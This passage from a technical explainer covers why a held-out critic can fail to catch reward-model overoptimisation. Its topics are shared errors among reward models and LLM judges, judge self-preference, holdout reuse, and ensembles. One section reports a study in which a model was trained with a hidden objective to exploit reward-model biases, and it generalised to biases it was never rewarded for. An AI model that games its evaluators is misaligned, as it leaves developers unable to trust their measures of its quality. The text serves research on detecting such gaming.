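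If the critics share half their error, as in the table, the correlation formula correctly puts the turn at $x=4$, where B starts to gain less than half a point for each point A gains. Developers could use that sign to detect the turn only if they knew that the critics shared half their error.

### Where shared errors come from

Critics that learn from the same labellers also learn their mistakes, as with the split-data reward models. Critics can also make the same errors outside the range of their training examples. For example, two critics trained only on letters with $x$ between 0 and 2 may both learn the rule "score = $x$", even if their training sets share no letters.

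A third source of shared errors is the base model, the network that developers pretrain on large amounts of text before adapting it to score outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured its effect using models that are now old and small. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries.

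All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Each then chose the best of 64 summaries, and the others scored its choice. The average scores were:

| Parameters | Model that chose the summary | Other models with the same base | Models with a different base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
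| 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the largest size, the gap was 0.25 for a critic with the same base model and 0.53 for one with a different base. The critic with the same base therefore missed about half of the gap measured with the other critic, and more than 70% of it at the two smaller sizes. Even the wider gap probably understates the inflation, because every reward model learned from the same comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect a similar understatement in Bai and colleagues' split-data experiment, where both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data.

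Their reinforcement-learning runs provide some evidence about the effect of shared comparisons. They evaluated the resulting policies with a larger T5 reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the training critics, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not. Heavier optimisation lowered the win rate in more cases when PaLM 2 was the evaluator. The two evaluators also differed in other ways, so the shared comparisons may not be the only reason.

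Changing the seeds did not remove some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues tuned an assistant on the average score of five reward models with different base models, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the labellers had shown no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the original posts. In a separate task that rewarded factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that tuning moves outputs so far from the training comparisons that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

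#### A judge that helped to build the system

The held-out judge may also have influenced the system before tuning began. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, an essay about document-search systems, describes how this can happen across a whole field. Researchers confirm that a language-model judge's scores match people's ratings of existing systems. Developers then build the same judge into new systems, where it reorders search results, filters training data or supplies labels. People confirm that the new systems are better. But the judge now also rewards systems for matching its own judgments, so a ranking based on its scores may put a worse system first.

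The essay illustrates the circularity with BM25, a classic method that ranks documents by keywords. If researchers defined the relevant documents as BM25's top 20 results, BM25 would earn a perfect score, however bad those results were. The essay argues the point but doesn't measure how far rankings have drifted. Still, developers should check where their data came from. If judge B filtered a public collection of letters that the assistant first learned from, B had already helped select outputs, even if the developers never used its marks themselves.

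### How often language models make the same mistakes

Developers often choose a judge from another company to avoid shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different such models really are. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

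| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of the questions they both got wrong, and making each model one standard deviation more accurate would raise this to about 74%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8.

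Two models on HELM, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The fact that two critics come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent.

These percentages are not estimates of $\rho$, the correlation between two critics' errors. Models with little else in common may agree because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and answering questions is a different task from marking letters. But all the models on a panel can agree on a wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual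 share ranged from roughly that level to 100%.

#### Judges that resemble the policy

A held-out judge can also share errors with the policy. If the policy writes a letter that states the wrong legal deadline, and the judge would have given the same wrong deadline, the judge passes the letter.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they used a measure of similarity that corrects for this, called CAPA:

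$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is how often the two models agree, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each answer, and $c_{exp}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and would share a wrong answer 3% of the time, so $c_{exp}$ is 0.52. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is $(0.76-0.52)/(1-0.52)=0.5$. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

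Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, including models outside its own family. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy. They caution that this does not establish causation, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing the model's abilities.

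They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The 130 models are now old, and the trend may not have continued. If it has, a stronger held-out judge may be more accurate than a weak one but share more errors with the first critic.

### A policy that has learned what evaluators reward

Using a held-out critic assumes that tuning on A doesn't specifically train the policy to exploit B's errors. That assumption could fail if the policy learned to seek whatever evaluators in general reward. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately built such a model at Anthropic, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

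Researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents, including news articles, research abstracts and company memos. The documents described a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 errors in reward models. For example, according to the study, reward models overrate recipes that contain chocolate and poems that end with extra lines about the poem itself.

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first on example responses and then by reinforcement learning. They removed any example response in which the model could have exploited one of the other five. At each stage they measured how often the model exploited an error when it had the opportunity, such as how many of its recipes contained chocolate:

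| Stage | The 47 errors in training | The 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
| After the invented documents | 21% | 20% |
| After example responses | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The model exploited the five held-out errors more often, even though training had never rewarded it for doing so. Two other choices of the five gave similar results. The effect depended on the documents, since models that had not seen them exploited the errors much less. The final model also sometimes exploited a new error that it had first read about in a news article in the prompt.

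This study had no second critic, but we can infer what would happen to one. Suppose that critic A, used for tuning, makes the 47 errors and critic B, held out, makes the other five. Tuning on A would also raise the scores B gives, because the policy would start to exploit B's errors too. B would therefore fail to detect the loss of quality, even though it had never influenced the tuning. The same would be true of any other reward model with errors that the policy had read about.

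We don't know how likely this is in ordinary training. The 52 errors were fictional, and Marks and colleagues had to simulate the reward because real reward models penalise responses that exploit those errors. But real training text includes research on the biases of reward models and judges, so a policy could in principle learn about actual errors in the same way. Liu and colleagues' policy fooled an uninvolved judge without invented documents, though perhaps only because the judges shared a weakness.

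### Finding a critic with different errors

The easiest remedy is to change as much as possible about the second critic, including its base model, its training data and the people who label that data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, changing the random seed for pretraining sometimes exposed twice the gap or more, and a different architecture and different pretraining text would probably do better. But developers of large models train on much of the same public text, and switching to another company's model made little difference on Helm.

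A different kind of evidence is less likely to repeat A's mistakes. Developers can run code to test it, and they can count specific features of other outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found the tendency to write lists with a simple pattern search, and the missing numbers by counting the numerical words in each summary. None of the reward models had penalised either change. A count shows only that the outputs have changed, so someone still has to decide whether the change is bad. Developers also have to think of the right feature to count.

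*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that only human judgment is safe in the long run, because developers can build any automatic evaluator into a system and optimise against it. They can do this even with panels of judges and judges with randomly varied instructions. The essay recommends collecting fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle.

The case for using human raters as the held-out critic is strongest when their judgments are new, because developers cannot train a system on judgments that haven't been made yet. But reward models do learn from past human judgments. If critic A, the one being optimised against, learned from hurried raters who were impressed by confident prose, a new group of hurried raters will tend to share its errors. Human raters make a better held-out critic if they have more time, expertise or access to the facts than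 the people whose choices trained A.

### Testing a critic before relying on it

Developers can test for shared errors by planting flaws. They take good letters, change a date or delete the refund amount, and check whether each critic marks the damaged version lower than the original. B's success on the flaws that A misses matters more than its overall success rate, because those are the flaws that tuning on A can exploit.

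Suppose the developers plant 200 flaws, with these results:

| | B catches it | B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches it | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| A misses it | 48 | 32 | 80 |

B catches 160 of the 200 flaws, or 80%. If its misses were unrelated to A's, it would also catch 80% of the flaws that A misses, but it catches only 60% of them. Some flaws may be hard for any critic to notice. The reason makes little difference to the developers, because B will overlook these flaws either way.

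A stricter version of the test repeats the measurement after tuning. The developers tune a small policy against A, have people find the false claims that remain in its letters, and measure what share of them B catches. If B caught 80% of false claims before tuning and catches 50% afterwards, tuning on A has also produced errors that B is worse at detecting. This takes more work, but it tests B on flaws that optimisation produced, rather than only on planted flaws that the developers thought of.

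Planted flaws may also be unrealistically easy to find. Marks and colleagues asked four teams of human investigators to examine their model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, the fastest in 90 minutes. All three had access to the training data and found the invented documents there, which would not exist if the flaw had arisen by accident. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed after more than 70 researcher-hours.

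#### Changing the form but not the content

Critics often share the error of rewarding formatting, and developers can test for it without a second critic. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) proposes the Evaluator Stress Test, which extends the idea of removing a feature from an answer and scoring the answer again.

For each output, the test creates five versions with a different form, for instance by turning bullet points into paragraphs or removing headings. Automatic checks reject versions whose meaning has changed, and the length must stay within 5%. The test also creates five versions that keep the form but paraphrase the text or reduce it to its key information. Let $\Delta_{form}$ be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and $\Delta_{content}$ the same difference for the reworded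 ones. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the test statistic is

$$G=\frac{\Delta_{form}}{\Delta_{form}+\Delta_{content}}$$

If a letter's mark drops by 0.6 when it loses its bullet points and by 0.2 when its text changes, $G$ is 0.75. Akter and colleagues flag outputs with $G$ above 0.6, because most of the score seems to depend on form. Developers can run the test on both critics. If both marks drop when the bullet points disappear, both critics reward bullet points, and B's rising score is weak evidence that the letters have improved.

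$G$ can be high even when form has only a small effect on the score, because a good critic should give a faithful paraphrase almost the same mark, so $\Delta_{content}$ can be close to zero for an excellent letter. $G$ can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues describe if rewording raises the score. In one of their own examples, the two differences are 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of 1.63.

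They combined the test with two other detectors and evaluated them together on 1,200 outputs that people had labelled. They report a **precision** of 74.2%, the share of flagged outputs that really exploited the judge, and a **recall** of 78.6%, the share of exploiting outputs that the detectors flagged. These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be the average over all eight. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system, which is more plausible as an overall result. At these lower figures, with 17.1% of outputs exploiting the judge, the system would flag about 215 of the 1,200 outputs, including about 61 false alarms, and miss about 51 real cases.

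The Evaluator Stress Test is much worse at catching faults that do not depend on form. Akter and colleagues constructed 150 examples of each of three such faults. On its own, the test caught 14% of confident false statements, 12% of answers that merely agreed with the user, and 18% of invented citations. A detector that tracked how closely the judge's scores followed human scores caught 67% to 71% of each.

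## How choosing by the held-out critic wears it out

A held-out critic, B, is useful only if developers act on its scores, for instance by stopping a run when they start to fall. But acting on the scores is a form of selection. A developer who releases the checkpoint that B scores highest is running best-of-n on checkpoints, with B as the critic. A developer who keeps a revised prompt because it raised B's score is also selecting by B.

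Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints of equal quality, and B's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 20 scores will be too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average, or about 0.09. Choosing that checkpoint does no harm, because the others are no better, but its score is no longer an unbiased estimate of its quality.

Choosing by B helps if the checkpoints differ in true quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner scores about 0.13 above the average checkpoint, and half of that is real. Developers may well want that gain, but once they choose by B, they can no longer use its score to measure the result.

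Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the inflation, because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all the scores together. If half the error variance is shared by all 20 checkpoints, the winner's score is about 0.07 too high instead of 0.09.

### Sampling error and systematic error

The 0.09 comes entirely from sampling error, which shrinks as developers add prompts. B also has systematic errors, which don't. Suppose the 20 checkpoints differ in how often their letters open with a compliment, and B overrates compliments. B's average score for each checkpoint would then be wrong even with unlimited prompts. If these errors also have a standard deviation of 0.05 across checkpoints of equal quality, the winner's inflation is:

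| Prompts | Standard error | Inflation from sampling error alone | Inflation from both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Scoring the winner again on fresh prompts has a similar limit, because it removes only the sampling error. With 400 prompts, half of the 0.13 inflation is sampling error and half is systematic error, so B's score on fresh prompts would be about 0.07 lower on average but still about 0.07 too high.

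### Why repeated use is worse than one choice

Choosing once from a fixed list is fairly safe, because the inflation grows slowly with the length of the list. With 200 equally good checkpoints instead of 20, it would rise only from 0.09 to 0.14. The inflation can grow much faster if each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones, as when developers repeatedly revise a prompt.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how choosing by a held-out critic wears it out. An entrant must guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels, and the leaderboard shows the accuracy of every attempt. The entrant submits 1,000 random sets of guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. The final entry uses the majority answer among the kept sets for each label.

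Each kept set does slightly better than chance on these particular labels, and the vote combines these small, lucky advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, the best single random set would score about 52.6%, but the combined entry would score about 61%. On new labels, both would be right half the time. For $k$ attempts and $n$ labels, the error from this attack grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for picking the best of a fixed list. A prompt optimiser that merges every small revision that happened to raise B's score could accumulate lucky gains in a similar way.

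Choosing by a holdout set can wear it out even when nobody intends an attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine on data with 10,000 attributes, all random and unrelated to the label. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in both the training set and the holdout set, each with 10,000 examples, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

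### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, **Thresholdout**, that stands between the analyst and the holdout data. For the writing assistant, it would work like this:

1. Compute B's average score for a candidate on the tuning prompts and on the held-out prompts.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, report the average on the tuning prompts.
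3. Otherwise, report the average on the held-out prompts with some random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold. In step 2, developers learn only that the two averages are close. In step 3, they learn more, but the noise hides how much any single prompt contributed. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing individual records.

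The guarantee covers $m$ questions, each of which may depend on all the earlier answers. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true average until the number of overfitted candidates reaches the budget $b$. The number of held-out examples must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\times\min\left\{b,\ \sqrt{b\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

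The number of questions has little effect because it appears only inside logarithms. The number of times a candidate overfits matters much more.

The theorem is little help in choosing a sample size. For 100 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of 0.1 and $\beta=0.05$, its constants would require about 14 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say they don't intend these values for direct use. In their simulation they used looser settings, with a threshold of 0.04, and 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the overfitting.

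Their proof allows the first estimate to come from any source, so developers could in principle use A's score, converted to B's scale, instead of B's score on the tuning prompts. They would then see B's score only when the two critics disagreed by more than the threshold. But A's score is usually inflated after tuning, so they might use up the budget quickly.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the **Ladder**, estimates only how good the best candidate so far is. The developers choose a step size, say 0.02. If a new candidate beats the best reported score by more than one step, the algorithm reports the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. If the best reported score is 0.70 and a revised prompt scores 0.713, the developers see 0.70 again. If the next revision scores 0.734, they see 0.74.

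On a scale from 0 to 1, the reported score can improve at most about 50 times, so developers learn very little from most questions. Random guessing also becomes less effective, since each lucky candidate raises the score that the next one has to beat. With a suitable step size, the error after $k$ candidates is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even if every candidate depends on the earlier answers. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $(\ln k/n)^{1/2}$. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, so developers don't learn how much worse a rejected candidate was.

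A second version of the Ladder sets its own step size, requiring an improvement of at least one standard error in a paired comparison. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and this version gave almost the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows only that the Ladder does little harm.

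### An accurate report of a wrong score

Both algorithms protect only against sampling error. They keep the reported score close to the average that B would give over all possible prompts of the same kind. If B overrates letters that open with a compliment, that average is too high, and the algorithms don't correct it. If B's systematic error is 0.3 and the algorithms guarantee accuracy to within 0.04, the developers could still overestimate quality by up to 0.34.

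The Ladder may even make this kind of error easier to miss. It ignores small gains because they may be luck, but a revision that exploits a strong bias in B produces a large gain, which the algorithm would report as a real improvement.

### Reuse did little harm in image benchmarks and competitions

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether almost a decade of reuse had made the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet benchmarks less reliable. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then evaluated old and recent classifiers on them. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower than on the original test set for CIFAR-10, and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

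Overuse of the old test sets could explain such a fall, but later classifiers should then have lost the most, since researchers had had longer to adapt them to the old images. The opposite happened:

| Benchmark | Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
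| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Across the classifiers, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of images, varying only how reliably people had matched an image to its label. Average accuracy differed by 14 points between the versions. They can't rule out that reuse of the old test set had inflated every classifier's score by the same amount.

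Competitions give a cleaner test because organisers often split the test data at random. Kaggle entrants see their scores on the public part during the contest and on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two scores in 120 competitions, the largest of which had about 35,000 submissions. Even among the top entries, any overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were mostly competitions with small test sets or a non-random split. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

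One possible explanation, which Blum and Hardt point out, is that entrants who only check whether they have beaten their previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Another is that classifiers tend to fail on the same images. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that two ImageNet classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. When candidates are similar, there are fewer chances for one to win by luck, as with checkpoints that share half their error.

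### Whether this carries over to critics

These results are reassuring about reusing prompts but provide little evidence about reusing a critic. A policy can make a wrong answer look right to a language-model judge by phrasing it well, but an image classifier is scored on whether it matches labels that people fixed beforehand. The benchmark studies also kept the same standard of correctness when they changed the images, so they measured sampling error, as a test of B on new prompts would.

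Conditions are less favourable even for sampling error, because developers often have only a few hundred prompts, far fewer than the 50,000 images in the old ImageNet set. Automated optimisers can also test many revisions without a person checking whether each makes sense.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep each version that scored higher on a small test set. They also scored every version on 600 held-out items. The final score on the small set was 13 to 20 percentage points above held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Most rewrites after the first were harmful. No other acceptance rule they tested did better over whole runs than keeping every higher-scoring version, so a stricter rule may reduce false gains without producing better instructions.

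The difficulty of the task also matters. In *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026), a search over prompt designs raised accuracy on the reused examples while accuracy on held-out examples fell. On an easier task, the search did not lower held-out accuracy because every design was perfect.

### Rejecting failures and training on the test

Some alignment researchers argue that using a test to reject finished models is fundamentally different from training on it. Suppose one in ten training methods produces a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and fails 90% of bad ones. If developers train 100 models using randomly chosen methods, about 10 will be good and 90 bad. About nine of each will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being good. Developers who reject failures and start again would need to train five or six models, on average, to get one that passes.

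Now suppose they add passing the test to the training reward, and a small change is enough to make a bad model pass. Training will probably make that change instead of making the model good. Nearly every model then passes, but only about 10% of those that pass are good. The test is now useless, whereas it stayed accurate when they only used it to reject models that failed.

The arithmetic is right, but the first result depends on three assumptions.

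**The candidates are independent.** Suppose instead that every candidate uses the same basic method, which has a 10% chance of being sound, and that the candidates are all good if it is and all bad if it isn't. Each failure is then evidence against the method:

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is good: independent candidates | Chance that the passing model is good: one shared method |
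|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

If the developers keep trying until a candidate passes, one eventually will, whether or not the method is sound. Across all such attempts, the chance of ending with a good model is 10%, the same as without a test. Real candidates lie between the two columns, and checkpoints from one run are probably closer to the second.

The assumption that the test stays equally accurate fails if developers study why one model was rejected and design the next one to avoid the same result. They may fix the fault, or they may remove only its visible signs. If bad models come to pass half the time instead of a tenth of the time, the chance that a passing model is good drops from 50% to 17%. Developers also usually choose the model with the highest score rather than the first one that passes, which favours models that the test overrates.

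**Good models must not be too rare.** If only 1% of candidate models are good, and they are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, rejecting failures raises the share of good models to about 2%. The 90% test would raise it to about 8%. A second, equally accurate test would raise it to 45%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent, which is hard to achieve with critics.

### When training on the test can be better

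The case against training on the test also assumes that the training leaves the share of good models unchanged. Bayes' rule separates the two effects:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds that a candidate is good. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates good candidates from bad ones. Training on the test usually lowers the second factor but may raise the first. The following figures are illustrative:

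| Use of the test | Good before testing | Likelihood ratio | Good among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting failures only | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Training on it, which only hides faults | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Training on it, which also improves some models | 40% | 3 | 67% |
| Training on it, which improves many models but ruins the test | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, but the developers are still more likely to end up with a good model than if they had used the test only to reject models that fail. Training on the test might have this effect if it starts early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass, and the good behaviour then persists as the model becomes more capable.

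So neither policy is always better. Training on B is better if it raises the prior odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio, but neither side of the argument offers measurements of these for real models. Developers can estimate the likelihood ratio by checking B against known faults in the tuned outputs. To find out whether training on B raises the share of good models, they need a measure of quality other than B.

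Selecting models with B is a middle case between leaving B alone and training on it. Selection exploits B's errors less efficiently than gradient training does, because it can only choose among existing candidates. But even in the most favourable case, with independent candidates and a fixed test, half the models that pass are bad, and the same test result can't distinguish them from the good ones.

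### Rules for using a held-out critic sparingly

Before the run, the developers set a budget for how often they will consult B and for which decisions. Any look that could change the next experiment counts against it, so a script can store scores without using up the budget as long as nobody opens them. The budget should cover the whole team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that under the Ladder, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Five engineers who each keep a separate record of their best score would therefore need about five times as many prompts as one.

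**Coarse answers help keep B reliable.** Dwork and colleagues prove that the chance of a misleading result grows at most in proportion to the number of different histories of answers the developers could have seen. Suppose B's marks run from 0 to 1 and there are 1,000 prompts. For a candidate fixed in advance, the chance that B's average is off by more than 0.1 is at most about four in a billion. Twenty pass-or-fail answers allow about a million histories, which raises the bound for the next candidate to about 0.4%. If no more than two of the 20 answers are failures, there are only 211 histories. Twenty scores with three decimal places allow about $10^{60}$ histories, so the bound gives no protection.

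The same reasoning suggests a check on automated research. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), one AI agent used a validation set to search for a good training method. A second agent, given only a short prompt and the training data, tried to reproduce the result. A short prompt can't carry much detail about the validation set, so gains that depend on that set's quirks should disappear, but gains that exploit a general bias in the critic could survive. A short instruction such as "open with a compliment" is enough to reproduce them.

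*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide, recommends a private test set and regular new examples. New prompts remove the advantage of checkpoints that were chosen partly because they happened to score well on the old ones, but developers also need to rotate the critic. They can keep using B to choose checkpoints and hold out a new critic. If both critics score a few of the same checkpoints, developers can compare the old and new curves.

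If developers tune the assistant against critic A and pick the checkpoint with critic B, they should use a third critic, C, for the final report. C should score the chosen checkpoint and the starting policy once, on prompts used for neither tuning nor selection, and its errors need to differ from those of both A and B. If the developers dislike C's result and go back for another checkpoint, C has become part of the selection and they need a new critic for the report.

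C also needs enough prompts. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Human raters suit C's role well because developers need them only once.

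## What is gained and lost by training on both critics

Developers who have a second critic can add its score to the objective and tune the assistant on both critics instead of holding the second one out. An output then has to score well with two critics that make different mistakes, so the result is usually better than with one. However, the developers no longer have an unused critic to check the result.

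### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three objectives for a group of reward models, known as an **ensemble**. If $R_i(y)$ is the score that critic $i$ of $k$ gives to output $y$, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score are

$$\bar R(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(y),\qquad R_{\min}(y)=\min_i R_i(y),\qquad R_{\text{var}}(y)=\bar R(y)-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_i\big(R_i(y)-\bar R(y)\big)^2$$

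Taking the mean of two critics' scores halves an error that only one of them makes, so a letter that A overrates by 4 points gains only 2. Taking the minimum removes such an overestimate completely, because it uses only the lower score. The variance penalty lowers the score of any output on which the critics disagree, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Here is how the three objectives rank two letters, with $\lambda=0.5$:

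| | A's score | B's score | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Letter 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 6.72 |

Taking the minimum score and penalising variance both lead to choosing the second letter. That choice is right if A's 9 is a mistake, but if B's 5 is the mistake, the first letter is better.

Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, but the raw scores of two reward models have no shared zero. If B's scores are consistently 5 points lower than A's, the minimum is always B's score and A has no influence. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to reward model training that pulls the scores of the two responses in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

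### The trade in the 100-letters example

Suppose again that quality and both critics' errors are independent and normal with variance 1, and that the developers now choose the best of 100 letters by the average of A's and B's scores. The average error has a variance of 0.5, so the average score has a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22. The winner's expected score is $2.51\times1.22=3.07$. Quality contributes 1 of the 1.5 in variance, so the winner's expected quality is two thirds of its expected score, or 2.05, compared with 1.77 when choosing by A alone.

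The average of the two scores still overstates the winner's quality by 1.02. Each critic gives the winner 3.07 on average, about 50% above its true quality. This error can't be detected from the two scores. The difference between A's and B's scores is independent of their average, so selecting on the average doesn't change how much they differ, and the critics disagree about the winner no more than they do about any other letter.

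More critics help if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average error of $J$ critics has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. For the best of 100 letters, this gives:

| Critics in the objective | Quality, ρ = 0 | Inflation, ρ = 0 | Quality, ρ = 0.5 | Inflation, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
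| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 0.72 | 1.94 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 0.46 | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 0 | 2.05 | 1.02 |

When the correlation between critics is 0.5, an unlimited number of them does no better than two independent critics. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* audited real reward models and found that four were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

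#### When the minimum is better than the mean

In this model, the mean is the best way to combine the scores, because a letter's expected quality depends only on their sum. Choosing the letter with the highest minimum score gives an expected quality of about 1.98. That letter's minimum score is about 2.65, so even the minimum overstates quality by about 0.67.

Rare, very large errors reverse the ranking. The critic described earlier measured quality exactly but gave 20 extra points to the one letter in 1,000 that contained a certain phrase. Suppose B has the same fault with a different phrase. Under the mean, either phrase adds 10 points, which is still enough to win. The chance that a batch of 1,000 letters contains at least one rewarded phrase rises from 63% with one critic to 86% with two, and the winner's expected quality drops from 1.4 to about 0.9. Under the minimum, a letter needs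 both phrases to benefit, so the developers almost always get the best letter in the batch, with a quality of about 3.2.

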